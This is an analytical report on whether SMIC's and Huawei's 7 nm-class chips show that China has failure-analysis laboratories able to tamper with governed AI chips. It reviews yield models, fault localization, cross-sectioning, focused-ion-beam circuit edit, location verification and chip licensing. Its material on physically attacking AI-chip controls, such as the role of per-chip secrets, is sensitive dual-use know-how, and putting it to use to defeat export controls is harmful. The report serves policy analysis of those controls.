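# What SMIC's and Huawei's 7 nm-class chips reveal about China's ability to analyze foreign AI chips

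## The inference and the chips it concerns

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is a Chinese company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Since 2021 or 2022 it has produced chips about as dense as those TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, markets as 7 nanometer (7 nm). SMIC makes them without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a printing technology that export controls keep out of China. Its best-known customer for these chips is Huawei. Chips this dense seldom work well at first, and fixing them usually requires laboratories that can find a fault among billions of transistors, cut the chip open at the right spot and sometimes rewire it.

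Some observers also reason that if China has such laboratories, it could use them on foreign AI chips, including chips built to report or restrict where and how they run. The question matters to Congress, which in early December 2026 was close to ordering safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips.

### SMIC, Huawei and HiSilicon

Huawei sells telecommunications equipment and smartphones and designs its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. HiSilicon's Kirin processors run Huawei's phones. Its Ascend chips are AI accelerators, which specialize in the large matrix calculations needed to train and run AI models. For years TSMC manufactured the best chips in both lines. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),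 a Washington think tank.

The United States then cut that supply. It put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. In two steps during 2020, it extended its controls to chips that foreign manufacturers made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. The company used chips it had stockpiled and turned to SMIC.

SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, N+1, made chips for cryptocurrency mining, which were on sale by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone whose Kirin processor SMIC had made on its next process, N+2. The inference about laboratories rests on the period between these two products. CSIS argues that SMIC was held back in 2021 by a lack of experience and skill with machines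 it already owned, and not necessarily by a shortage of machines. Someone therefore learned how to make the process work, and chipmakers learn that largely by studying chips that fail. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC had received significant technical advice from foreigners, so the people who learned this may not have been Chinese.

The Ascend chips are harder to interpret as evidence about SMIC. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, joins two large computing dies (a die is a single piece of silicon). Epoch AI, a research organization that compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's in 2026, cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both. The number of 910Cs is therefore only partly evidence of Chinese manufacturing skill, because some contain Taiwanese dies. The 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, depends much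 more on SMIC, which makes its computing dies on a newer process called N+3. That process has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units, of which about 430,000 would still be 910Cs.

### What "7 nm-class" means

"7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chip manufacturing technology, and no feature on the chip has to measure 7 nanometers. In this report, "7 nm-class" means comparable in density to the generation TSMC sells as 7 nm.

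A chipmaker prints each layer of a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths. SMIC's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers, and a single exposure cannot cleanly separate lines whose centers are less than roughly 80 nanometers apart. The densest wires of a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nanometers apart. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometers, can print them in one exposure. Without it, the manufacturer has to make a single layer through several rounds of printing and etching, called multipatterning. Each round has to line up with the last to within a few nanometers, and each adds time, cost and another chance of a defect.

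TSMC reached mass production at 7 nm by 2018 without EUV, as CSIS points out, though it had the full support of its foreign suppliers. SMIC's achievement therefore has a precedent. EUV adds reliability, speed and scale. Despite the ban on EUV machines, SMIC was still able to buy most of the other equipment it needed legally, including advanced tools for inspecting and measuring wafers. As SMIC makes denser chips without EUV, Epoch AI expects more complex multipatterning to lower its throughput and raise its costs and risks.

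### Yield and failure analysis

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes them, that work. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects fall at random. If there are D of them per square centimeter and a die has an area of A square centimeters, the chance that the die escapes them all is

Y = e^(−D × A).

Defects lower the yield of large dies most. If D were 0.2, to take an illustrative value, about 82 percent of phone-sized dies of one square centimeter would work. That share would fall to about 45 percent for dies of 4 square centimeters, roughly the size of each computing die in the Ascend 950, and to 26 percent for dies of 6.65 square centimeters, as in the 910C. A good yield on phone chips therefore does not guarantee a tolerable yield on AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the lower yield of large dies is probably why Huawei moved to smaller ones when it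 came to rely more on SMIC.

Manufacturers raise yield by finding the causes of faulty chips and correcting the process or the design, over and over. This is yield learning. The laboratory side of it is failure analysis, the work of establishing where and why a chip fails, and three of its operations matter for the inference:

- **Fault localization** narrows a failure from a whole chip to a small region, wire or transistor. Analysts run electrical tests and look for physical signs, such as a spot that gives off heat or faint light when it should not.
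- **Cross-sectioning** cuts through the chip at a chosen spot so that a microscope can image the layers from the side. A broken wire or a badly filled contact then becomes visible.
- **Circuit edit** cuts or adds connections in a finished chip, usually with a focused ion beam, an instrument that removes or deposits material at nanometer scale. Designers use it to try out a correction before they pay for new masks.

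Engineers who do this on their own chip have its layout, list of circuits and test patterns, so they know what each part is and how to exercise it.

### Governed accelerators

A governed accelerator is an AI chip with built-in means to report or restrict where or how it is used. The idea became prominent in policy debates with *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required license were valid and up to date.

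Location verification gives an outside party reliable evidence of where a chip is. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds puts the chip within a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds, for example, puts it within 1,500 kilometers. The signature ties the reply to one chip only as long as the key stays secret.

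*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which cryptographic mechanisms let a chip perform operations only if it holds a license. The chip checks the license itself, so it needs no standing connection to a server. If the manufacturer or a regulator declines to renew the license, the chip stops working. Location verification can show that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be, but licensing could make that chip useless, which gives whoever holds it a much stronger reason to attack the mechanism.

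Very little of this is on the market. In December 2025, Nvidia announced fleet-monitoring software, which it described as an optional service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a chip runs. It also said that its GPUs (the processors it sells as AI accelerators) contain no hardware tracking or kill switches. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Its strongest feature is attestation, which checks that a GPU is genuine and that its configuration has not been tampered with. Software on the customer's machine collects measurements from the GPU, which are signed using certificates on the chip, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. According to Nvidia, attestation works on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

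On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (younger companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its software so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software covered a little over 100,000 GPUs at that point. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million GPUs in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Legislation may soon go further. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would make the Commerce Department require safeguards against diversion on exported advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's recollection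 that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could of course track the chips, though they put nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people who said that by early December the bill had cleared the last negotiations over its place in the annual defense package, which Congress had not yet passed.

Even if it becomes law, the act might not add anything new to the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster has said he will propose operating licenses for advanced processors next year, according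 to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). So location reporting exists as software with some cryptographic support from the hardware, and mandatory licensing of AI chips is still a proposal.

The two differ mostly in security. CNAS found in 2024 that many of the parts already exist, but that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the chip. It estimated that hardening them would take 18 months to four years. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that withstands physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states. A Chinese state laboratory would be such an actor, and SMIC's chips are relevant as a clue to how capable such a laboratory might be.

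### The inference in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Production at this level needs fault localization, cross-sectioning and circuit edit.
2. SMIC and Huawei have such production.
3. People and laboratories that China can direct did the analysis, and did it in China.
4. The ability carries over to foreign chips.
5. It is enough to threaten the controls on governed accelerators.

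All of this evidence is indirect. Neither SMIC nor Huawei fully describes its failure-analysis laboratories in public, so outsiders have to infer the companies' skills from their products. That inference is uncertain, because a factory can ship working chips either when its engineers understand every fault or when it throws away most of each wafer and somebody covers the loss. The phrase "production at this level" covers both cases, but making a few thousand costly chips requires much less analysis than making millions of affordable ones.

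The steps can also fail separately. If SMIC's engineers localized and cross-sectioned thousands of faults but HiSilicon never needed to rewire a finished chip, the chips' production would not be evidence of skill in circuit edit, the operation closest to tampering. If foreign advisers and equipment vendors solved the hardest problems, the chips would prove that somebody had the skill, but not that China could use it for another purpose. Applying the skill to foreign chips would be harder, because Huawei's engineers have the design files for a Kirin processor but would have none for an Nvidia GPU. They would first have to do some reverse engineering, which means recovering a chip's structure or function without those files.

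The last step depends on the control as much as on the laboratory. If the control is a program that the customer installs, a smuggler can leave it out without any laboratory work. With a hardware license, it matters how much work it takes to unlock each chip. An attack that takes months and destroys the chip is a serious threat if it yields a secret that unlocks every other chip of the same model, but it yields little if each chip holds its own secret. Where inspectors can visit, a control may not have to prevent tampering, and CNAS suggested that chips that permanently show signs of tampering could be secure enough in such cases.

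Because the inference depends on all five steps, it can also be much less likely to hold than any one of them. For illustration, if each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A false step would remove one reason to believe that China has capable chip-analysis laboratories, but it wouldn't make the threat unlikely, because China could have such laboratories in universities, state institutes or other chipmakers regardless of what happened at SMIC.

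## How chipmakers find defects and raise yield

To lower D, the density of fatal defects, a manufacturer's engineers have to identify the defects. Step 1 of the inference is that they need fault localization and cross-sectioning to do this at 7 nm-class density. Circuit edit helps the chip's designer more than the factory, so the argument for it is different.

### What the yield formula shows and leaves out

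Larger dies gain more yield when defect density (D) falls. Under the simple formula, Y = e^(−A × D), halving D from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the yield of a 665 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, from 26 to 51 percent, and that of a 400 mm² die from 45 to 67 percent. Each wafer would then produce nearly twice as many working 910C-sized dies, but only about 50 percent more of the smaller ones.

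The formula assumes that defects land independently of one another. On real wafers they tend to cluster, for example where a machine has shed a patch of particles. A die with five fatal defects is no more useless than a die with one, so clustering leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls its predictions for large chips "badly pessimistic." A common correction, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses to estimate the cost of chips, adds a parameter c for the clustering:

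Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c).

A small c means strong clustering, and as c grows the result approaches the simple formula's. With c = 2 and D = 0.2, the 665 mm² die yields 36 percent instead of 26, while a 100 mm² die barely changes (83 percent instead of 82). Someone estimating D from a reported yield of 26 percent on the large die would get 0.2 with the simple formula but about 0.28 with the clustered one.

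Neither formula covers systematic defects, which *Defect Diagnosis Techniques for Silicon Customer Returns* (Girard, Bosio and colleagues, 2023) attributes to interactions between the process and the design. Suppose the process cannot reliably print one shape in the layout. Every die contains that shape, so dies repeatedly fail at the same spot, and cleaner machines don't help. If such a flaw ruined 40 percent of dies, the yield of the 400 mm² die at D = 0.2 would fall from 45 percent to 27 percent. Engineers can recover the whole loss with one correction, but only if they know which shape is at fault.

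*Root Cause Analysis and Correction of Single Metal Contact Open-Induced Scan Chain* (2018) describes how engineers found a defect in a 90 nm chip that yielded only about 34 percent. Most of the failures occurred in one kind of test. The engineers used software to identify a suspect wire, polished the chip down to it and probed it. They traced the failure to a single metal contact that did not connect.

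### From a failed test to a short list of suspects

In the first electrical test, a tester feeds each die patterns of ones and zeros. A die fails if its output differs from what the design should produce. Designers connect the chip's storage cells into long "scan chains" so that the tester can reach logic deep inside. In test mode, the tester shifts a pattern in along a chain, lets the logic run briefly and shifts the result out. Girard and colleagues give the example of a wire that a defect holds at 0. A pattern that should set the wire to 1 exposes the defect, as long as the rest of the circuit passes the error on to a point the tester can read. Commercial software generates the patterns from the circuit design.

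At this stage the suspect area can be anything from one block of the chip to the whole die. Memory faults are easier to locate, because the address of a bad bit gives its row and column. Some failures can't be narrowed down even this far, because nobody can reproduce them. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that when chips were returned for analysis after failures in service, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of cases. Those faults had escaped the factory's tests, and some of the returned chips were probably sound, since it can be difficult to tell which chip in a system is bad. A die that fails on the wafer should therefore be easier to work with.

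Diagnosis software then turns the failing patterns into a list of possible defect locations. Some programs look up the failures in a stored dictionary of simulated faults, while others trace back from each wrong output through the gates that could have caused it. Both kinds need the circuit list, the test patterns and the tester's readings, and the layout makes their results more useful. According to Girard and colleagues, analysts very rarely open a chip when the list has more than five candidates, because physical analysis is expensive and cannot be repeated on the same spot. At 7 nm, conventional software does not always produce a short list, and even a single candidate can be a wire that runs through several metal layers or a cell with more than a hundred transistors.

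Scan diagnosis still greatly reduces the area to search. In the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), Limbecker, Wu and colleagues describe a failure at a GlobalFoundries plant in Dresden that scan diagnosis narrowed to a square 10 micrometers on a side, one four-millionth of the area of a 400 mm² die. Siemens' *Tessent scan diagnosis at IPFA* (2021), a vendor's account of its own software, claims that modeling faults inside individual cells shrinks the remaining search area tenfold at 5 and 7 nm. Results also depend on how the designer built the test circuits. Lesly Endrinal of Google and Szu Huat Goh of Qualcomm warned in a 2023 industry roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that compressing test patterns, which chipmakers do to save tester time, can make diagnosis much less accurate.

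### Watching the chip run

If the list is too long or too doubtful, the analyst can observe the chip while it fails. *A Practical Tutorial on Electrical Fault Isolation of Digital SoCs* (2025) says this is sometimes still necessary after software diagnosis. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so analysts can look through the back of the chip, where 7 nm-class designs have no wires to block the view. In photon emission microscopy, a sensitive camera detects the faint glow of transistors that conduct when they should not. In laser probing, the analyst aims a laser at a transistor and reads its switching from small changes in the reflected light.

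To use either method on a logic fault, the analyst normally has to power the chip and repeat the failing test pattern, and then needs the layout to match a bright spot to a circuit. The chip owner's security features can interfere with this work. *Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) reports that analysts at a November 2025 user group discussed how to disable zero-trust firmware without compromising the rest of the system.

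The wavelength of light limits how precisely optical tools can locate a defect. Transistors give off light with wavelengths of 1,200 nanometers and above, which Endrinal and Goh say limits the resolution to about 240 nanometers. Six of the most tightly packed wires on a 7 nm-class chip fit within that distance. Lasers with shorter wavelengths can resolve finer detail, but silicon absorbs visible light, so the analyst first has to thin the chip to less than 5 micrometers without breaking it. Endrinal and Goh call this highly challenging and risky.

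These limits worried people while 7 nm was in development. *Optical Fault Isolation and Nanoprobing Techniques for the 10 nm Technology Node* (Rahman, Ganguly and colleagues, 2015) reports promising results from the best available methods on Intel test chips, but concludes that both optical localization and nanoprobing needed further improvement for 7 nm. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018. SMIC reached 7 nm after that, when the methods already had a record of working at that density.

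Marginal faults, which appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, are also hard to locate optically. *A Multi-Modal Diagnostic Workflow for Marginal Scan Transition Failures* (2026) reports that such faults are becoming more common in advanced logic and that scan diagnosis or a single optical method often cannot locate them. Its workflow is to combine several methods and then open the chip.

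### Opening the chip

The remaining stages destroy the chip, starting with delayering. In current practice, analysts use a beam of xenon ions to remove the metal layers one at a time. They have to stop at the right layer and keep the surface flat enough for needles to land on. Kirby and Gu's *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* shows a 5 nm chip that analysts stripped from its tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts, using changes in electrical current to tell when each layer ended. Kirby and Gu work for Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the instruments. They put the resolution of optical methods at hundreds of nanometers and that of electron-beam probing at tens of nanometers, or a few transistors.

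Nanoprobing then narrows the search to one transistor or wire. The analyst places fine needles on its contacts, varies the voltage and compares the current with that of a working neighbor. In ordinary fast memory, electrical tests can identify a faulty cell but usually not which of its six transistors is faulty. Nanoprobing can identify the transistor, and Thermo Fisher Scientific has demonstrated the measurement on a commercially available 7 nm sample. In irregular logic, the analyst needs the layout and the circuit list to know where to place the needles. *Efficient Fault Localization and Failure Analysis Techniques for Improving IC Yield* (Oberai and Yuan, 2018) describes software that links the two, so that an analyst can click on a wire in the circuit diagram and see where it runs on the chip.

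Even after engineers trace a defect to a single transistor, they may need to locate it more precisely. The transistors in 7 nm-class chips are FinFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins, and one transistor often has several. In *A Review of Defect Localization Techniques in FinFET Devices*, Dahanayaka (2026) of IBM says that engineers cannot identify the defective fin with needles alone. The paper reviews methods that scan an electron beam across the transistor while the needles measure the resulting current. These methods can find the defective fin and where along it the defect lies.

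Needles also have trouble measuring fast signals. In *Failure Analysis for AI and Advanced Semiconductors*, Lockledge (2026) puts the limit for measuring changing signals at this scale at about 0.1 gigahertz, while chips run at up to 6 gigahertz. A fault that appears only at full speed is therefore hard to catch with needles. Lockledge's company, Tiptek, is developing faster probes, so it has a commercial interest in this gap.

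Finally, the analyst uses a focused ion beam to cut a cross-sectional slice from the suspect spot and images it in a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through the slice and can resolve detail at the scale of atoms. Chuan Zhang of Nvidia, in another 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, says that advanced chips need slices thinner than 30 nanometers. A square 10 micrometers wide contains more than 300 possible slices of that thickness, so the analyst has to narrow the search to a very small area before cutting. Cutting in the wrong place usually reveals nothing and may destroy the defect.

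### Success rates, time and volume

Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* puts the success rate of physical analysis on the most advanced logic chips at less than 5 percent without nanoprobing and more than 90 percent with it. According to Thermo Fisher, analysts used to exceed 90 percent without nanoprobing, but the rate fell with each generation, so it was presumably higher at 7 nm than on the newest chips. Thermo Fisher sells nanoprobing equipment, but its claim that nanoprobing raises the success rate is credible because customers describe the need in similar terms. Zhang, whose employer buys chips and does not sell probes, calls nanoprobing an essential step.

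The time this takes depends on how well the earlier stages went. Limbecker and colleagues estimated that an operator slicing and looking by hand would have needed two to three hours for their 10-micrometer square. Their automated method took 15.5 hours, though it ran unattended, and they thought better settings could have cut that to under three. At the last stage, Kirby and Gu expect a microscope to process 5 to 10 slices an hour. Siemens claims that scan diagnosis with machine learning has shortened the physical-analysis cycle by 85 percent. The last two figures are the vendors' own and probably describe favorable cases.

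In normal operation, GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant physically analyzes hundreds of shorts and leaks and several thousand memory and logic failures each year, on top of routine wafer inspection. GlobalFoundries dropped its own 7 nm process in 2018, so the plant's chips are less dense than SMIC's. A factory learning a harder process might make fewer wafers, but it would likely need to understand its failures at least as well.

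Even so, a chipmaker would not need much equipment. If 3,000 analyses a year took two to three hours each, they would require 6,000 to 9,000 hours, or roughly one instrument running day and night. Preparation, repeats and nanoprobing would add to that, but a laboratory with a handful of instruments and a trained staff could still do the work. This is an ordinary expense for a company that builds chip factories.

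### What leading laboratories do at 2 nm

The methods have advanced since 7 nm was new. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026), a conference paper from October 2026, presents three failures on 2 nm devices, whose transistors have gates that wrap all the way around the channel. One of the listed authors works at IBM Research, according to ASM International (2026), which organizes the conference. According to the paper, optical methods worked very well for many generations, but shrinking devices now need finer resolution than those methods can provide. In each case, the engineers combined photon emission with nanoprobing and voltage contrast, in which a faulty connection looks brighter or darker than its neighbors under an electron beam. They probed the lowest wires and then isolated transistors, and they confirmed the cause with a TEM cross-section.

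One failure was in the circuitry around a memory array. The other two were in a frequency divider and a 100-inverter ring oscillator, both simple circuits that process developers use to check whether their transistors work. So the engineers used the full sequence even on circuits far easier to diagnose than a processor.

Manufacturers are making similar investments. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a new workflow that Intel built to improve yield on its latest transistors. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes work by TSMC and Thermo Fisher on electron-beam probing of A16, a TSMC process that delivers power from the back of the chip and so blocks the usual optical view.

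SMIC's 7 nm-class chips do not have these structures, so older methods are enough for its analysts. The recent work matters for step 1 because even companies with the best inspection tools and software still pay for physical analysis.

### How much of this can a chipmaker avoid?

Engineers can learn a good deal about defects without opening chips. In-line inspection scans wafers between production steps and records particles, broken patterns and misaligned layers. This should be especially useful to SMIC, because misalignment between rounds of printing is a characteristic problem of multipatterning and engineers can measure it directly on the wafer. But engineers cannot reliably tell from inspection which flaws will make a chip fail, and inspection misses some that will. Kirby and Gu say that electrical tests at the end of production are catching more defects despite comprehensive inspection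 beforehand. Thermo Fisher benefits from that conclusion, but the Dresden plant's practice is consistent with it.

Inspection records are more useful when combined with software diagnosis. If the software identifies a wire as a possible fault and inspection found a particle at the same coordinates, engineers may be able to explain the failure without cutting into the chip. *Accelerating Failure Analysis through Scan Diagnosis and Defect‑Data Correlation for Yield Improvement* (2026) matches the two kinds of data to shorten failure analysis on advanced chips.

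Test structures make defects easier to locate. These are simple circuits, such as memory arrays and chains of contacts, that a factory builds onto its wafers to measure the process. Because each one is regular or tests only one thing, a failure narrows down the cause. If a chain of a million contacts stops conducting, at least one contact is open. To learn why, an engineer still has to find and inspect it, as the 2 nm cases show.

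Statistical diagnosis is the strongest alternative. The diagnosis report for a failing die may list several possible causes, but the wrong ones tend to vary from die to die while the true cause recurs. Suppose software examines 300 failing dies and lists a break in the third metal layer as a possible cause for 180 of them. If such a break would appear on only 60 lists by chance, given the amount of wiring in that layer, the layer probably has a real problem. Siemens sells a program that does a more careful version of this calculation, using only the diagnosis reports to estimate how many failures each cause accounts for.

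That can show a process engineer which machine to check first, and sometimes the check will find the cause. But "a break in the third metal layer" can have many causes, such as a particle, a badly etched trench or a trench that copper did not fill, and each needs a different correction. Siemens itself presents the program as a way to choose which dies to send for physical analysis. *Accelerating Time to Market with Unified Scan Diagnostics and Volume-Based Defect Detection* describes a production system with the same purpose, in which chips go directly from statistical analysis to physical analysis. The optical stage is therefore easier to skip than the cross-section.

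Foundries often lack some of the designer's software and test patterns, but they can compensate by examining many failed dies. *Enabling Volume Electrical Fault Isolation Workflow with Automation to Enhance Throughput* (2025) describes a semi-automated search for the few dies whose defects glow detectably, and reports that success rate and cycle time improved eightfold. Block, Sakamoto and Lundquist (2012), from an instrument maker, claimed a success rate above 90 percent for an image-based method that did not need logic diagrams. With either method, someone still has to open a chip at the end.

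Practitioners expect to keep analyzing failures inside the chip, although they complain about it. For *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), Kottur, Takia and colleagues surveyed about 100 people in the industry. Respondents rated the future importance of fault isolation inside the chip at 7.5 out of 10 and of physical analysis there at 7.0. Some commented that traditional failure analysis had become too slow and too costly, and 72 percent thought that non-destructive methods needed improvement more than destructive ones. Many respondents work in failure analysis or sell tools for it, so their ratings are weak evidence that it is necessary. The complaints are better evidence, because people who find a method slow and expensive would presumably drop it if they had a good substitute.

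### How strong "required" can be

None of this work compares factories with and without a failure-analysis laboratory, so the case that physical analysis is required rests on what successful manufacturers do. They all seem to do it, and the substitutes mainly reduce the number of chips they open. It would be very surprising if a manufacturer raised yield on a new 7 nm-class process, especially on large dies, without localizing faults and cutting cross-sections. The case for nanoprobing at 7 nm is good but weaker, because the most dramatic figures come from a vendor and apply to denser chips.

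A manufacturer that accepts low yield could get enough working dies without extensive laboratory work, by adjusting machines, watching inspection data and discarding the dies that fail. It could also draw on engineers who had solved similar problems at another company and would recognize many failures from a wafer map or a test result, and SMIC reportedly had foreign advice. How much laboratory work we can infer from SMIC's chips therefore depends on how high its yields became, and how quickly.

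A chipmaker also does not have to do this analysis itself. Commercial laboratories sell failure analysis, and Electronic Device Failure Analysis publishes a directory of providers. The software that Oberai and Yuan describe can export just part of a layout, so an outside laboratory can examine a fault without seeing the whole design. A chipmaker could therefore get cross-sections without having its own specialists, or could handle simple cases in-house and send out the difficult ones.

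## Circuit edit and whether Huawei needed it

Factories use fault localization and cross-sectioning to learn what went wrong in manufacturing. Circuit edit mostly helps when the factory made the chip as drawn but the design is wrong.

Suppose the first samples of a new processor freeze whenever two of its blocks exchange data, and the engineers suspect that a control signal goes to the wrong gate. They can take a finished sample, cut the suspect connection, add the right one and run the test again. If the sample now works, they order new masks with the correction. Without this edit, they would have to order the masks first and wait weeks to find out whether they had guessed right.

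The 486 processors that Intel showed running at a trade fair in April 1989 would not have worked as manufactured, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a 2011 Intel paper by Livengood, Tan and colleagues. Engineers had repaired them by cutting a wire in the second metal layer and adding a tungsten connection 400 micrometers long. *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, by Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, describes this technique, called circuit edit, as a critical step in Intel's debugging ever since. Intel's engineers use it to remove "blocking bugs," check corrections to logic and timing, and make engineering samples. EAG Laboratories, an American service laboratory, says in *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) that it repeats successful repairs on hundreds of chips, so that other teams and customers can start work before the corrected version exists.

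None of this raises yield, because an edit repairs one chip and doesn't change the next wafer. But circuit edit overlaps with failure analysis. If a long wire leaks current, an analyst can cut it in two and see which half still leaks. Chen, Longoria and colleagues used an edit to isolate part of a circuit and pinpoint a failure (*Application of Plasma Focused Ion Beam Technique in Advanced Technology Nodes*, 2022). *Failure Localization Technique for Metal and Transistor Defects* (2023) reports three cases in which engineers used edits to find the defect without needles. A factory that has nanoprobing can usually find defects without edits.

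### How an edit works

The ion beam operator works from the layout, a file that gives the position of every wire on every layer. With the designer's help, the operator plans where to cut and connect, and decides which wires in the way are expendable. Empa, a Swiss research institute, asks customers for much of this information in advance. Its *Checklist for Chip Modifications by FIB* has blanks for the number of metal layers and the coordinates of each cut, and Empa will not do the work if the customer cannot name the metal.

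After opening the package, the operator aligns the chip with its layout file by matching a few visible features to their positions in it. The instrument can then move to any coordinate, even if the target isn't visible. Sometimes the operator first digs down to an unimportant structure near the target to use as a closer reference point.

The beam can reach a chip's circuits from the front or the back. From the front, it goes down through the metal layers, which suits wires near the top. Livengood and colleagues say that ten or more metal layers make it virtually impossible to reach the transistors' signals this way. From the back, the operator grinds and polishes the silicon, uses an infrared camera to find the place through the remaining silicon, and digs a trench that stops just short of the transistors. Chipmakers have had instruments for back-side work since 1996.

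To cut a wire, the operator aims the beam, usually of gallium ions, at it until the beam has knocked the metal away. Gases let into the chamber speed this up. To add a connection, the operator opens a hole to each of two wires and lets in a gas that contains tungsten or platinum. The beam breaks down the gas where it strikes, leaving metal that fills the holes and forms a strip between them. A different gas leaves insulation instead of metal. The engineers then retest the chip on a tester or in a complete system.

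According to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, chips with many basic corrections of this kind work essentially as the revised product will. But *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) warns beginners that even experts sometimes fail. Akerson's employer, Thermo Fisher, has little reason to exaggerate how hard its instruments are to use.

### What makes 7 nm-class chips harder to edit

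Livengood and colleagues wrote that the smallest hole needed for circuit edit has historically been three to four times the minimum feature size of the process. They expected it to be about 70 nanometers for a 22 nm process and less than 40 for an 11 nm one. In 2020, EAG Laboratories said the smallest hole that current equipment could make was 100 by 100 nanometers. On a 7 nm-class chip, a hole of that size would span two or three of the most closely spaced wires.

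EAG nevertheless says it has edited 7 nm chips for customers in the research and development phase. Its engineers open a large area, make smaller windows inside it, and cut and make connections within those windows. EAG says this works on any process if the engineers can find a spot with enough clearance. A laboratory that claims to edit 7 nm chips may therefore be able to reach only some of the connections on such a chip, rather than rewire any transistor at will.

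Depth is as much of a problem as width. The operator has to stop at the right metal layer and leave most of it intact, judging by an image that forms from electrons knocked loose as the beam digs. In 2016, Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh, in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, worked out how this scales. If every feature shrinks by a factor α, the area of each pixel in the image has to shrink by α². To get the same number of ions into the smaller pixel, and so an equally clear image, the beam must dig 1/α² times as deep. But the metal layer is also thinner by α, so relative to its thickness the digging grows by

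1/α³ ≈ 2.9 for α = 0.7,

the usual shrink from one generation to the next. Over three generations the problem becomes about 25 times worse. The three Intel engineers thought it had reached "the feasibility limit," though they hoped for relief from finer beams and better detection of the electrons.

Editing a chip from the back can damage its transistors. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, found that a standard 30-kiloelectronvolt ion beam left only 17 nanometers of a transistor fin intact, while a 5-kiloelectronvolt beam left much more. Annapurna's layouts are also so dense that digging reference marks often destroys working circuitry. However, a weak beam normally gives a poorer image. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes a compromise in which engineers expose the area with the weak beam, cover it with a protective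 layer, and make the edit with the strong beam. The electrical behavior of test devices changed only slightly, and the engineers went on to edit a chip made on a 7 nm process.

This is better evidence than a service laboratory's advertisement, because the engineers presented their method and measurements to other specialists. It shows that back-side editing at 7 nm is possible, but one case study gives no success rate. *Research by Fondazione Bruno Kessler on Strategies to Improve the Yield* (Novel, Demenev and Ferrario, 2024) reports recovering about 90 percent of the defective channels on a custom chip, but its abstract doesn't give the chip's process generation, so the result can't be applied to 7 nm.

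Laboratories and instruments differ in which process nodes they can edit, so owning a focused ion beam is weak evidence that a laboratory can edit a 7 nm-class chip. Eurofins FQL's *LSI circuit correction*, from Japan, offers edits on products from 2 micrometers down to 28 nm, while EAG, part of the same Eurofins group, advertises 7 nm. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Circuit Edit Systems* rates the older Centrios instrument for 14 nm and larger, and the company markets the successor, the Centrios HX, for chips below 7 nm.

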